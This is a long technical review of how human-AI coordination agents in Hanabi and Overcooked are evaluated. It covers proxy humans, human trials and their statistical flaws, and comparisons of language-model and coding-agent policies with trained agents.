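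1. A level-1 agent works out which cards it may be holding as if its partner's past moves had come from π₀. A hint of "red" then tells it which cards are red and nothing else. Given those beliefs, it learns the best way to play from that point on.
2. A level-2 agent interprets past moves as if a level-1 partner had made them. Such a partner gives hints that help someone play a card, so a hint of "red" now also suggests that a red card may be playable.
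3. Each later level interprets past moves as those of the level below.

A level-*k* agent with observation history τ uses the beliefs P(*s* | τ, π_*k*−1) about the state *s*. Separate runs produce very similar policies because they all start from the same random policy and leave little room for arbitrary choices at later levels. The method requires a separate stage of training for each level and a simulator that can play out hypothetical games from the agent's beliefs.

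This may be why the level-4 agents did so well with the challenge bots. People also start from what a hint literally means and ask why a sensible partner would give it. But the level-6 agents scored almost five points lower. They also used a different learning algorithm, so we can't tell from the table whether the extra levels or the algorithm caused the drop.

An agent can't use such reasoning to derive the rule that the *oldest* card is the chop, because the newest card would work just as well if everyone agreed on it. It has to learn this convention from someone, and level-4 agents scored only 5.19 with a bot that relies on it. Chirra and colleagues' coding agents did far better with the same bot once they had the written rules, so the task itself wasn't too hard.

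### What "human-like" has to specify

Both types of Hanabi bot can be called human-like, and both descend from the H-group conventions. Yet the level-4 agents scored 14.5 points more with the challenge bots than with the rule-based bots. Skill can't explain this gap, because the two types of bot scored 23.80 and 21.05 when paired with their own copies. The challenge bots probably tolerate unfamiliar play better because they learned from many styles before practising by self-play, while a rule-based bot may interpret every hint strictly by convention.

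A researcher who calls a partner human-like should therefore state what the players it models had agreed on before the game. A score of 5.19 with the Will-Hanabi bot shows that an agent would have trouble joining players who expect everyone to know the rules of H-group Level 1, but not that it would fail with a family playing Hanabi for the first time.

The human partner's skill matters too. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) compared two Hanabi agents, both built with human data, to human experts who had each played for more than 500 hours. The agents tended to do better with non-experts than with experts. With expert partners, the human experts clearly outscored both agents. Each group played few games, but a single score for all human partners would have hidden this pattern.

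Results also depend on whether the partner changes its behaviour during the game and which version of it the evaluator used. Dizdarević and colleagues reported a score of 21.04 for level-4 agents playing with the challenge bots, while Chirra and colleagues reported 19.70. The bots' own scores also differ by about a point between the two papers. A one-point lead over a score from another paper is therefore not good evidence of progress.

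### Generative and language-model proxies

Newer work tries to replace the single average player with a varied group. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) uses a generative model to produce many different partners and trains an agent with the ones that agent handles badly. Forty people then played with the trained agent and competing agents in Counter Circuit and a kitchen with two possible dishes. This is the right way to test the agent, but it doesn't directly test whether the generated partners play like people, because an agent can also benefit from practising with partners that are varied but not humanlike.

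Language models can simulate a person who talks as well as acts. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) gives simulated users different personalities in a cooking simulator and compares them with real participants. The simulated users reproduced most of the differences between types of people, especially in how much they trusted the assistant and how they felt about interruptions. They were less accurate about how much people do in parallel.

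The simulated users' remarks were about as long as real users' remarks, but the simulated users spoke to the assistant much more often, probably because the program repeatedly prompted the model to decide whether to speak. This is a serious fault in a test of coordination, because an assistant that relies on being told what its partner wants would get that information steadily in the simulation but not in a real kitchen.

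*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes a study by Seshadri and colleagues, who compared simulated customers with real people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on customer service tasks for online shopping. Changing the language model that played the customer changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations also underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Because the direction of the error varies with task difficulty, an evaluator can't correct it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

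These tasks are quite different from sharing a kitchen, so the size of the errors may not carry over, but the method of checking can. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) puts simulated participants through reconstructions of published experiments on people. It first measures whether they show the same effect in the same direction, and separately whether the effect is as large. A proxy that adapts to its partner as people do, but ten times as fast, could pass the first test and fail the second.

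People who played with Carroll's self-play agents in Overcooked's Cramped Room layout learned to stay out of the corner that the agents needed. To test whether a proxy learns the same thing, an evaluator could pair it with those agents, count how often it blocks the corner early and late in the game, and compare the decline with that of the human players. The 2019 proxy would fail because it has no memory and so can't learn during the game. A language-model proxy might pass, but it might also give way from the first timestep, which would make an agent that never yields look like a good teammate.

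## Testing with real people

Unlike a proxy human, a real player may get annoyed, try to break the agent or work out its habits during the game. The table compares five trials in which people played Overcooked with AI agents. In the third, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested their training method, COLE, for *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*.

| Trial | People | Agents each person met | Kitchens | Length of a game |
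|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues, 2019 | 60 | 1 of 3 | 5 | 400 timesteps |
| *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, 2021 | 114 | 5 | 5 | 300 timesteps (1 minute) |
| Li and colleagues, 2023 | 130 | 2 of 5 | 5 | About 400 timesteps (1 minute) |
| Kang and colleagues, May 2026 | 40 | 7 | 5 | 1 minute |
| Zhang and colleagues, November 2026 | 73 | 6 | 2 | 200 timesteps |

### The 2019 trial

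Carroll and colleagues paired each person with one of three agents, trained by self-play, by population-based training or with a model of human play. Everyone played the five kitchens in the same order. In three kitchens, people scored higher with the agent trained with the human model than with either of the others. In the remaining two, they scored about as high with it as with the better of the other agents. In some cases, people scored significantly higher with it than with another person.

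An analysis of variance, which compares differences between groups with variation within them, showed that the agent had a significant effect (*F*(2, 224) = 6.49, *p* < .01). The agent trained with the human model also did significantly better than the self-play agent (*p* = .01).

The second result depends on which games the analysis includes. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games after looking through the recordings. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early. In many others, the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. The players knew their partner was an AI, and the researchers suspect they were testing its limits. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite significant (*p* = .06), while the advantage over population-based training remained significant. The paper reports the overall effect in that analysis as *p* < .01,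 but the reported *F*(2, 250) of 4.10 corresponds to *p* ≈ .02.

It is reasonable to remove games in which the person never moved. But a person who keeps bumping into an agent that won't give way may stop cooking and start experimenting with it, and removing that game would hide a fault of the agent. The number of games removed was similar across agents (11 for self-play and 15 for each of the others), so any bias is probably small. It would be safer to set the removal rule before the trial and have someone apply it without knowing which agent played.

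The agents also differed slightly from those in the published simulation. Carroll and colleagues improved the training settings after the human trial and reran only the simulation. This may partly explain why the differences between agents were smaller with people than with the proxy.

### How the 2019 analysis treated repeated games

The 224 in *F*(2, 224) is the error degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent observations left after estimating the averages. The 60 people each met one agent, so comparing each person's average score would leave 57. The analysis must have counted each game as a separate observation. It adjusted for "player index", but it can't have adjusted for each person separately, because that would have left at most 236 degrees of freedom even with all 300 games, and the analysis with the uncooperative games had 250.

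Games by the same person aren't independent, because a good player tends to do well in every kitchen. If each person plays *m* games and the correlation between those games is ρ, the variance of a group's average is larger than the usual calculation assumes by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

About four games per person remained in the main analysis. If ρ was 0.3, the factor is 1.9, so *F* falls from 6.49 to about 3.4 and the *p*-value rises from about .002 to about .04. If ρ was 0.5, the *p*-value is about .08. The agent trained with a human model still did better in the trial, but the evidence for this is weaker than reported.

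An evaluator can avoid the problem by first averaging each person's results across games, or by using a *mixed model*, which estimates each person's skill along with the agent's effect.

### Fictitious Co-Play and the 2021 trial

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* introduced Fictitious Co-Play as a way to train agents for people without recording any human games. It works in three steps:

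1. Train 32 agents by self-play with different random seeds, so that they can settle on different conventions.
2. Keep three copies of each agent: one from before training, one from when it earned about half its final reward, and the finished agent. This gives 96 partners at several levels of skill.
3. Freeze these partners and train a new agent with partners drawn from the pool at random, so that it learns to maximise its average return across them.

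Since the partners can't change, the new agent has to do all the adjusting. The earlier copies require no extra training, yet with a proxy human, the full method averaged 10.6 deliveries in 540 timesteps, compared with 4.7 without them. Training with 128 self-play agents instead of 32 raised the average only to 10.8.

The researchers recruited 114 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each person played 20 games and changed partners after every game. After every second game, they said which of their last two partners they preferred. The researchers used a mixed model to account for differences in skill between players.

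The Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soups on average. The paper reports *t*-values, which depend on the number of games as well as the size of the difference between two agents' averages. The degrees of freedom imply an average of 456 games per agent, so the difference, measured in standard deviations, is roughly *t*√(2/456).

| Fictitious Co-Play compared with | *t* | Approximate difference |
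|---|---|---|
| An agent trained with a human model | 7.8 | 0.5 standard deviations |
| Population play (32 agents trained with each other) | 8.2 | 0.5 |
| Self-play | 12.3 | 0.8 |
| Fictitious Co-Play without earlier copies | 14.4 | 1.0 |

The last row is surprising because half-trained agents don't play much like human beginners. Evidently, training partners don't have to resemble people to be useful. The researchers point out that people stood still much of the time, which finished self-play agents rarely do, so an agent trained only with those agents had little experience with a partner who stands still.

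The mixed model still assumes that one agent's advantage over another is the same for everyone. If some people benefit much more than others, the uncertainty is larger than the model estimates, though probably not by enough to reverse differences of this size. The results are now mainly of historical interest, because newer agents outscored Fictitious Co-Play when playing with people in both 2026 trials in the first table.

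### The COLE trial

COLE builds up a population of agents one at a time and trains each new agent mostly with those that other agents coordinate with poorly. Li and colleagues had each student play every kitchen twice, once with COLE and once with one of four rivals, in random order, so about 32 students tested each rival. COLE scored highest in Asymmetric Advantages, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. In Cramped Room, all the agents did about equally well except the one trained by self-play.

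At the end, the students compared their two partners on a seven-point scale. In the table, 0.5 means no preference and 1 means a strong preference for COLE.

| Rival | Preferred partner | More fluent | Easier to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Population-based training | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| MEP | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

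The scores are average strengths of preference, but Li and colleagues read a score above 0.8 as a probability of more than 80% that COLE will do better. If the seven points are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, a score of 0.67 could mean that everyone slightly preferred COLE, or that two thirds strongly preferred COLE and one third strongly preferred the rival. A developer would want to know which, so researchers should also report the share of people who preferred each agent.

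### Trials in 2026

Kang and colleagues tested *state blocking*, a method in which training partners lose points for getting close to certain states, such as a cook standing in a particular spot. The partners then have to find other ways to do the job. The final agent trains with these partners and with copies of itself.

Each of the 40 participants played 35 games, one with each of seven methods in each of five kitchens. They didn't know which method they were playing with, and the order varied between people. The state-blocking agents had the highest average score in all five kitchens (*p* < .001), though the *p*-value doesn't show how large the advantage was. They also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for teamwork. Kang and colleagues drew the agents from five training runs per method, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky run.

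Zhang and colleagues extended Fictitious Co-Play to many kitchens. They trained self-play agents across randomly generated kitchens and kept earlier copies of them. They then trained a new agent with partners from this pool, again across many kitchens. The new agent also learned to predict the next state of the game, which requires anticipating its partner's actions.

In tests with 73 people, it scored significantly higher than its five rivals across two kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. It had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the rivals had trained in the kitchen they were tested in. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating.

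Zhang and colleagues compared the returns with Welch's *t*-test, which assumes that two agents' scores came from different groups of people. But the same people played with every agent, so the test ignored which scores came from the same person. This mistake usually makes a test too cautious, so it is less worrying than the problem in the 2019 analysis.

Each team tested its own new method but not the other's, so the two trials don't show which method works better with people.

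### One agent per person or several

A trial in which each person meets several agents needs far fewer people. Suppose scores with any one agent have a standard deviation σ of 40 points across people, and the correlation ρ between one person's scores with two different agents is 0.6. With 60 people and three agents, assigning 20 people to each agent gives the difference between two agents a standard error of

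√(2σ²/20) ≈ 13 points.

If all 60 people play with every agent, it is

√(2σ²(1 − ρ)/60) ≈ 5 points.

People can also say which partner they prefer only if they have met more than one.

When each person plays with several agents, earlier games affect later ones. People get better with practice, so an agent that always came last would have an advantage. Randomizing the order removes this advantage on average, but people may also carry over habits. Someone who has just played with an agent that never gives way may start giving way to the next one. An evaluator can check for this by looking only at the first agent each person played with, but with 40 people and seven methods, that leaves about six people per method.

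Carroll's and Li's teams had people play the kitchens in a fixed order, so differences between kitchens can't be separated from the effects of practice. For this reason, Li and colleagues didn't compare scores across kitchens.

Some trials put more than one person in a team. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) tested three agents with 30 people, some of whom played in teams of two people and one agent. Each such team provides only one score because both people share it.

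### Game length, speed and delay

Most of these games are too short to test sustained coordination. Participants in the 2021 trial earned 10 cents per dish and an average bonus of $6.74, which works out to about 3.4 dishes per game. The trial therefore could not detect a partnership that would break down after ten dishes.

Playing many short games doesn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues tested CooT, an agent that learns from recent play with its partner, by having 36 people play eight games of 200 timesteps with each of four agents. People had time to learn each agent's habits, but every game started with a clean kitchen, so plates couldn't pile up on the counters over the full 1,600 timesteps.

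*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used single games of 2,400 timesteps, partly to compare how well agents adapt within a game. This length suits the purpose much better, but each game took only four minutes because it ran at ten timesteps per second, twice the speed of the 2021 trial. If a person takes a quarter of a second to react, the kitchen moves on by two or three timesteps at the faster speed and about one at the slower. Trials should therefore report game length in seconds as well as timesteps.

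Internet delays have a similar effect. On Li and colleagues' platform, the player's browser sends each key press to a server, which chooses the agent's action, updates the game and sends back the new state. Each timestep lasts about 150 milliseconds, so a 300-millisecond delay puts the player two timesteps behind. If one agent also takes longer to compute its moves, people may judge it a poor teammate when it is only slow. The evaluator should record the delays and, if necessary, slow the faster agents down to match.

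### Instructions, pay and recruitment

People can play differently depending on what they know about their partner, as the uncooperative games in 2019 suggest. Practice can also affect how they play. Participants in the 2021 trial first cooked alone, while Li's students practised with a behaviour-cloned agent. Practising alone teaches people the controls without getting them used to a particular partner.

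A bonus gives people a reason to cook instead of playing around, but how they earn it can affect the results. In the 2021 trial, every dish earned the same amount, and the average bonus was larger than the $4 base pay. Li and colleagues paid an extra 5 yuan for reaching a target score in each kitchen, such as 160 points in Cramped Room, with either partner. A student who reached the target with the first agent had less reason to try hard with the second. Since the order was random, this shouldn't favour either agent, but it could make the difference between them look smaller.

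Recruitment limits who the result applies to. Of Li's 130 students, 70 had never played Overcooked and only seven considered themselves experts. An agent that suits beginners may frustrate experts, so scores are worth reporting separately by experience if each group has enough people.

Li and colleagues also excluded 18 of the 148 people they recruited, for reasons such as leaving answers incomplete or giving zero points for everything. Some of the zeros may have been careless, but others may have come from people who disliked both partners.

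### When the person does the adapting

A person who learns an agent's habits can raise the team's score and so hide how rigid the agent is. Carroll's players did this when they learned to stay out of the corner the self-play agents needed.

The COLE trial has an even clearer example. In Coordination Ring, the MEP agent always went counterclockwise, and people quickly learned to plan around it. COLE changed its route to suit the situation, which led to more conflicts. MEP earned slightly more than COLE with people, who also rated it higher for teamwork, contribution and how well they understood its intentions. But with the proxy human, which can't learn, MEP did worse than COLE.

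Li and colleagues call the ratings a misconception because it was the people who adapted. That seems too dismissive, since MEP was easier to understand and a predictable partner can be a good one. But the ratings don't measure how well MEP would work with someone who insists on going clockwise.

People can also adapt to an agent without the team's score changing. In a study in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people delivered a growing share of the dishes over several games with an agent, but the team's score stayed about the same. Pairs of people improved over their games. The paper attributes the steady score to the agent's ability to do most of the work alone, which masked any improvement by the person.

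To find out how much a team's score depends on the person knowing the agent, an evaluator can compare three groups of people. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Agent | People new to the game | People who practised with other agents | People who practised with this agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 80 | 110 | 160 |
| Flexible | 120 | 150 | 160 |

General practice adds 30 points with either agent. Knowing the particular agent adds another 50 points with the rigid one but only 10 with the flexible one. A trial would show no difference between the agents if it tested only people who knew their agent well, but a large difference if it gave everyone a new partner every minute.

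Which column matters most depends on how people will use the agent. The last column may matter most for a kitchen robot that works with the same cook for years. For an agent that works with strangers, the middle column matters most, or the first if those strangers are also new to the task.

The evaluator can also ask some participants to keep a fixed habit, such as always going clockwise, so that only the agent can adjust. In recordings of ordinary games, the evaluator can check whether collisions become rarer because the person waits more often or takes longer routes, which would mean the person is doing the adapting.

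### Team score, preference and felt fluency

People don't always prefer the partner they score highest with. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*. According to the news site OpenGov Asia, 29 people took part. They played Hanabi with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules, and with an agent trained by Other-Play, without knowing which was which.

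The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every question. They generally viewed the learned agent, Other-Play, negatively, even though it had done very well with other AI agents. One plausible reason is that people found its hints hard to interpret and couldn't tell how it would interpret theirs.

The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the scores were equal. For example, if the difference between a person's average scores with the two agents had a standard deviation of 5 points, a trial with 29 people could estimate the average difference only to within about 2 points, which could matter in Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25.

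Scores and preferences also differed in the 2021 Overcooked trial. People preferred the agent trained with a human model to the population-play agent (*p* = .003), although teams delivered about the same number of soups with each. They preferred Fictitious Co-Play to the agent trained with a human model only narrowly (*p* = .047), although Fictitious Co-Play scored about half a standard deviation higher. One participant liked partners who would "let me hand them tomatoes/plates" because the partners moved faster than the participant did. An agent that ignores such offers and cooks alone might still earn a high score.

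*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* describes a larger Hanabi experiment, in which 241 people judged AI teammates. Several properties of the agents predicted people's preferences better than the team's final score did. The researchers could measure these properties without people, and they included how varied an agent's actions were and how well it worked with other AI agents. These are correlations across a limited set of agents, so making an agent's actions more varied won't necessarily make people like it more.

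Felt fluency, or how smoothly the game seemed to go, also differs from preference. Li's students rated COLE only slightly more fluent than MEP (0.60) but preferred it somewhat more (0.68). A single question about teamwork can't separate fluency from liking the agent or being pleased with the score.

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) used data from 409 people to develop questionnaires that measure how cooperative a partner seems and how much the pair feels like a team. In its Hanabi study, 94 people each played two rounds with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned one. Ratings of a human partner are a useful reference for ratings of an agent, because even two people who have just met may not find their first game together very fluent.

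## Comparing language-model agents with trained agents

A language model can play a cooking game it has never practised, so it has had no chance to develop habits that work only with a copy of itself. That makes it a promising partner for strangers. Comparing it fairly with a trained agent is hard, though, because the two often receive different information and choose from different actions, and the language model usually takes much longer to decide.

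### Two versions of one study

In 2023, Agashe and colleagues paired a GPT-4 agent with a copy of itself in the five original Overcooked kitchens. In the 2025 version of the study, they repeated this with GPT-4-turbo and three other models. Both versions used the same trained agents for comparison, which Carroll's team created in 2019. The last column adds the stronger self-play agents that Gessler and colleagues trained later. Every score is for an agent playing with a copy of itself.

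| Kitchen | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4-turbo (2025) | Self-play, 2019 | Population-based training, 2019 | Self-play, Gessler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 220 | 173 | 199 | 217 | 259 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 280 | 260 | 167 | 190 | 278 |
| Coordination Ring | 180 | 140 | 191 | 174 | 214 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 180 | 152 | 170 | 199 |
| Counter Circuit | 160 | 160 | 122 | 140 | 163 |

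GPT-4 beat both of the 2019 agents in four kitchens, and GPT-4-turbo beat them in three. In Coordination Ring, GPT-4-turbo earned 51 points less than the self-play agent, the value of more than two soups, although the 2025 paper states that GPT-4-turbo matched or outperformed the trained agents in every kitchen.

The choice of baseline matters even more. GPT-4 performed about as well as Gessler's agents in three kitchens and much worse in two, while GPT-4-turbo did worse in all five, though only slightly in Counter Circuit. This comparison is fair only if the games were the same. Gessler and colleagues configured their software to match the original rules and let both cooks see the whole kitchen. They don't state how long an episode lasted, but programs that coding agents later wrote for the same software treat timestep 400 as the end of the game, so the lengths probably match.

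The 2023 paper reports a standard deviation of zero for GPT-4, because the agent always made the same choice in the same situation. That figure doesn't measure how much the score would change with a slightly different prompt, and another experiment in the paper suggests that it could change a great deal. In a new kitchen called Gated Delivery, a cook carrying a soup can't open the gate to the serving area, so the other cook has to open it. The GPT-4 pair scored zero there until the researchers told the agents to help their partner when the situation called for it, after which the pair scored 180 points.

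The 2025 scores vary, and they are consistent with three games per kitchen. For example, games scoring 160, 180 and 180 points would produce the average of 173.3 and error of 6.67 reported for Cramped Room.

### The scores with the proxy human

Both versions also paired the language model with Carroll's proxy human. Each cell gives the scores from the two starting positions.

| Kitchen | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4-turbo (2025) | Agent trained with a human model | HSP |
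|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 160 / 180 | 160 / 160 | 156 / 164 | not reported |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 180 / 140 | 180 / 200 | 73 / 179 | 300 / 217 |
| Coordination Ring | 160 / 160 | 160 / 140 | 126 / 130 | 160 / 161 |
| Forced Coordination | 120 / 80 | 120 / 80 | 59 / 77 | not reported |
| Counter Circuit | 140 / 120 | 140 / 100 | 70 / 58 | 107 / 107 |

The scores from the first position are identical to the 2023 scores in all five kitchens, although the model had changed. Scores move in steps of 20, so some would match by chance, but four of the five scores from the other position changed. Agashe and colleagues may have carried over the 2023 results for the first position instead of replaying those games.

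The 2025 version used a single game from each position because of cost and time. The 2023 version lists a standard deviation of zero here too, which is hard to explain if the games were repeated. GPT-4 may always have made the same choice in the same situation, but the proxy moves at random when it gets stuck, which could still have varied the scores.

With so few games, a difference of one soup means very little. In Counter Circuit, the language models' lead over the agent trained with a human model is larger than that, and so is HSP's lead in Asymmetric Advantages. The table therefore supports the claim that GPT-4 could cook with an unfamiliar partner, but it gives little support for ranking GPT-4 against the best trained methods of the time.

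### What the language model didn't have to do

At each turn, the language model received a written description of the kitchen, including the shortest distance in steps to every dispenser, pot and counter, and which of them the partner was blocking. A program removed every action that was impossible at that moment. The model then picked one of the remaining actions, such as "put onion in c0", and another program found the shortest path and carried out the action.

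A trained agent receives the same facts encoded as a grid of numbers and picks one of six basic actions at every timestep. It has to learn from experience how to walk around a counter.

This difference affects play with unfamiliar partners. Gessler and colleagues found that much of the cross-play gap in these kitchens came from agents reaching positions they had never practised. A path-finding program works from any position, so the language model's interface removes much of that problem. Some of the language-model agent's robustness may therefore come from the path-finding program rather than the model.

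Another problem is that the instructions in the 2025 version use the same wording for familiar and unfamiliar partners, telling the agent that it and its partner have already agreed on a set of conventions. Two copies of the agent do receive the same conventions, but the proxy human has not agreed to any.

Two controls would show how much the language model itself contributes. One is a simple rule that always picks the nearest useful action from the model's list of high-level actions and uses the same path-finding program. Agashe and colleagues included such a greedy baseline in two maze-chase games, where GPT-4-turbo easily beat it. They did not include one in Overcooked. The other control is an agent trained by self-play with the same list of actions.

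The simple rule might do fairly well, because much of an ordinary game probably consists of routine steps that need little thought about the partner. GPT-4-turbo could play full games of Overcooked competently, even though it picked the best next action in fewer than 40% of hand-picked situations in which the partner mattered.

In Hanabi, where the partner's beliefs matter on nearly every turn, GPT-4-turbo averaged 13.33 points when paired with a copy of itself, compared with about 24 for trained agents. That score depended on an extra step in which the model checked each move for fatal mistakes. Without either this check or a separate step for interpreting the partner's hints, it lost all three lives in every game. The paper reports a score of 4.33 for those games, which would score zero under the usual rules.

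### Time and cost per decision

The game paused while GPT-4 chose each action, which wouldn't happen in real-time play. A soup takes at least nine high-level actions: six to pick up and place three onions, then three to fetch a plate, fill it and deliver the soup. A pair that earns 200 points by delivering ten soups therefore makes at least 90 choices, or about 45 per cook.

The 2021 trial with people ran at five timesteps per second. At that speed, a model that takes two seconds to answer would lose ten timesteps per choice, or 450 over 45 choices, which is more than the 400 timesteps in a game. If it answered in a fifth of a second, it would lose only 45. Agashe and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were too slow for real-time use. An evaluator can measure the effect of the delay by letting the game clock run while the cook stands still until the model answers.

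Calling a model for every choice also limits how many games researchers can run. Six agents form 30 ordered cross-play pairings. With 1,024 games per pairing and 90 choices per game, a full test in one kitchen would take about 2.8 million calls. This helps explain why results for language-model agents are often based on only a few games.

### Simple games in which language models fail

Hayler and colleagues removed most of these complications. They tested language models in nine small games that need almost no skill, so a low score probably reflects poor coordination. They also explained cross-play to the models and told them to aim for a high score with independently developed partners.

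The researchers used two kinds of language-model agent. A *text agent* calls the model for every move. A *code agent* uses the model once, to write a program that then plays the game.

In one game, two players start at opposite ends of a tunnel and have to swap places. The middle is only wide enough for one, so one player has to wait, and nothing in the game indicates which. The game is based on a video of two Waymo cars that each kept trying to give way to the other. Text agents using Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 had high failure rates in seven of the nine games.

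The models' reasoning was fragile in the Cat-Dog game. Hayler and colleagues gave each model the same situation 100 times. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so the signal carried no information about the animal. Changing the labels from "on" and "off" to "red" and "blue" made the GPT models choose the safe option more often and two smaller models choose it less often, even though the payoffs stayed the same.

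The researchers also told the models that their partner was an identical copy. A model with a consistent view of which signal was natural could then have used it and earned full points. Instead, GPT-5.2 removed the barrier in only about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. In the rest, it relied on a code it didn't have, turning on the light for both animals.

Code agents often based their conventions on word order. Many programs matched the first animal, cat, with the first light setting, "on". Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so "off" meant cat. A program written from a German description might reverse the animals, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in the alphabet.

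Such habits can also help. In the version of Tiny Hanabi with two equally good conventions, nearly all the programs matched A with 1 and C with 2, and they scored almost perfectly with each other. A trained agent that ignores the labels would have had to take the safe option and score lower. In the original version, the best convention was the reverse, A with 2 and C with 1, so the same habit lowered the cross-play score.

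Hayler and colleagues then wrote a short set of general principles that developers could agree to put in their prompts. Under these principles, an agent should reject any plan that depends on a convention or a role that could just as well be swapped. With the principles, the text agents consistently removed the barrier in the Cat-Dog game. Failure rates fell in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2, but code agents improved in only two games. The principles also made agents too cautious in games where they needed to build a convention as they played.

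### How coding agents write their policies

Chirra and colleagues revisited the question in November 2026 with newer models and a different procedure. Their coding agents can test and revise a program before submitting it:

1. The language model receives the game's rules, a template for the program, and tools for editing files and running code. It can't see the game's source code or use the internet.
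2. The instructions ask for a program that will do well with independently written partners, and warn against private conventions.
3. The model writes a program, watches it play with its own copy, and revises it for up to two hours. It never sees a cross-play score.
4. The model submits the version it expects to do best with strangers. From then on, the program plays without any further calls to the model.
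5. The researchers repeat this six times for each model, with differently worded prompts and no shared files, and test every pairing of different runs over 1,024 games.

This comparison is fairer than the one with GPT-4 because the programs see only what a trained agent would see from the same place, and they choose from the same basic actions. However, they are given the written rules and a description of the goal, which a trained agent has to learn from its rewards.

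The table gives cross-play returns in the six OvercookedV2 kitchens, where one of the cooks cannot see the recipe. The third column gives the best result among the trained methods that Chirra and colleagues list. One of these methods, GAMMA, trains an agent with partners produced by a generative model.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Best trained method | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
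|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo cook, Simple | 36 | 112 (state augmentation) | 174 | 197 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo cook, Wide | 40 | 62 (Other-Play) | 162 | 193 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded, Simple | −55 | 46 (Fictitious Co-Play) | 129 | 130 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded, Ring | −12 | 83 (MEP) | 133 | 130 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-time, Simple | −81 | 7 (GAMMA) | 155 | 168 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-time, Wide | −30 | 23 (Fictitious Co-Play) | 202 | 120 | 177 | 218 |

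All four models beat every trained method in every kitchen, but some of those methods were weak baselines. MEP and GAMMA had hardly learned to cook, since they earned fewer than 25 points in most of these kitchens even when paired with copies of themselves.

The scores of ordinary self-play agents paired with their own copies are a harder standard. Claude Fable 5.1's programs, paired with programs from other runs, beat those scores in four of the six kitchens. In Test-time Wide, for example, they scored 218 points, while the self-play agents scored 194. The exceptions are the two grounded kitchens, where pressing the button that reveals the recipe loses 5 points and self-play agents avoid this penalty by using private signals.

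The programs also did well in Yokai, even without the memory aid that shows players the cards they have already seen.

| Version | Best trained method | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine cards, memory aid | 4.8 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Nine cards, no aid | 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Sixteen cards, memory aid | 0.0 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

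For comparison, pairs of people averaged 5.7 points over 25 games of the nine-card version without the aid.

Weaker models did much worse. In the simpler test-time kitchen, GPT-5.5's programs scored 127 points when paired with copies of themselves but 33 when paired with programs from other runs.

### What the programs do during a game

The programs are readable, so we can see how they handle an unfamiliar partner. In one program that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote for the simpler test-time kitchen, the cook who can see the recipe places markers on the counters as a signal. If the other cook leaves the pot empty for 20 timesteps, or starts with the wrong ingredient after the signal has been in place for 10 timesteps, the program tries a different arrangement of markers, up to four times per game.

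For the wider kitchen, the same model wrote a program whose cook tracks 17 possible explanations of its partner's behaviour, including that the partner isn't signalling at all. The cook updates their probabilities based on how the partner's position and direction change around each delivery. In another of the model's programs, the cook offers the partner an empty plate when it can't interpret any signal. The partner, who knows the recipe, can then fill the plate with the right dish and hand it back.

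Many of the programs also have time limits that keep a pair from getting stuck. In a demo cook kitchen, a cook written by GPT-6 Astra waits if its partner seems to be bringing the last ingredient, but stops if the pot hasn't changed for six timesteps.

### Pairing different models

Chirra and colleagues also paired programs written by different models. In every OvercookedV2 kitchen and Yokai version they tested, these mixed pairs scored higher than pairs of agents from different runs of the best training method. Programs by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 generally made the best mixed pair. Some mixed pairs still scored noticeably lower than each program did with a copy of itself.

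Pairing programs written by different language models is a stronger test than pairing six runs of one model, because the models come from different companies and write their programs with different tools. But all the partners are programs written by language models that had much the same instructions. Outside Hanabi, the researchers didn't pair these programs with trained agents or models of human play.

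### Hanabi with written conventions

For Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues gave the coding agents a written guide to Level 1 of the H-group conventions. They paired the agents' programs with the challenge bots, which learned from human games, and with the rule-based Will-Hanabi bot.

| Agent | Own copy | Other runs | Challenge bots | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, no guide | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
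| GPT-6 Astra, with guide | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
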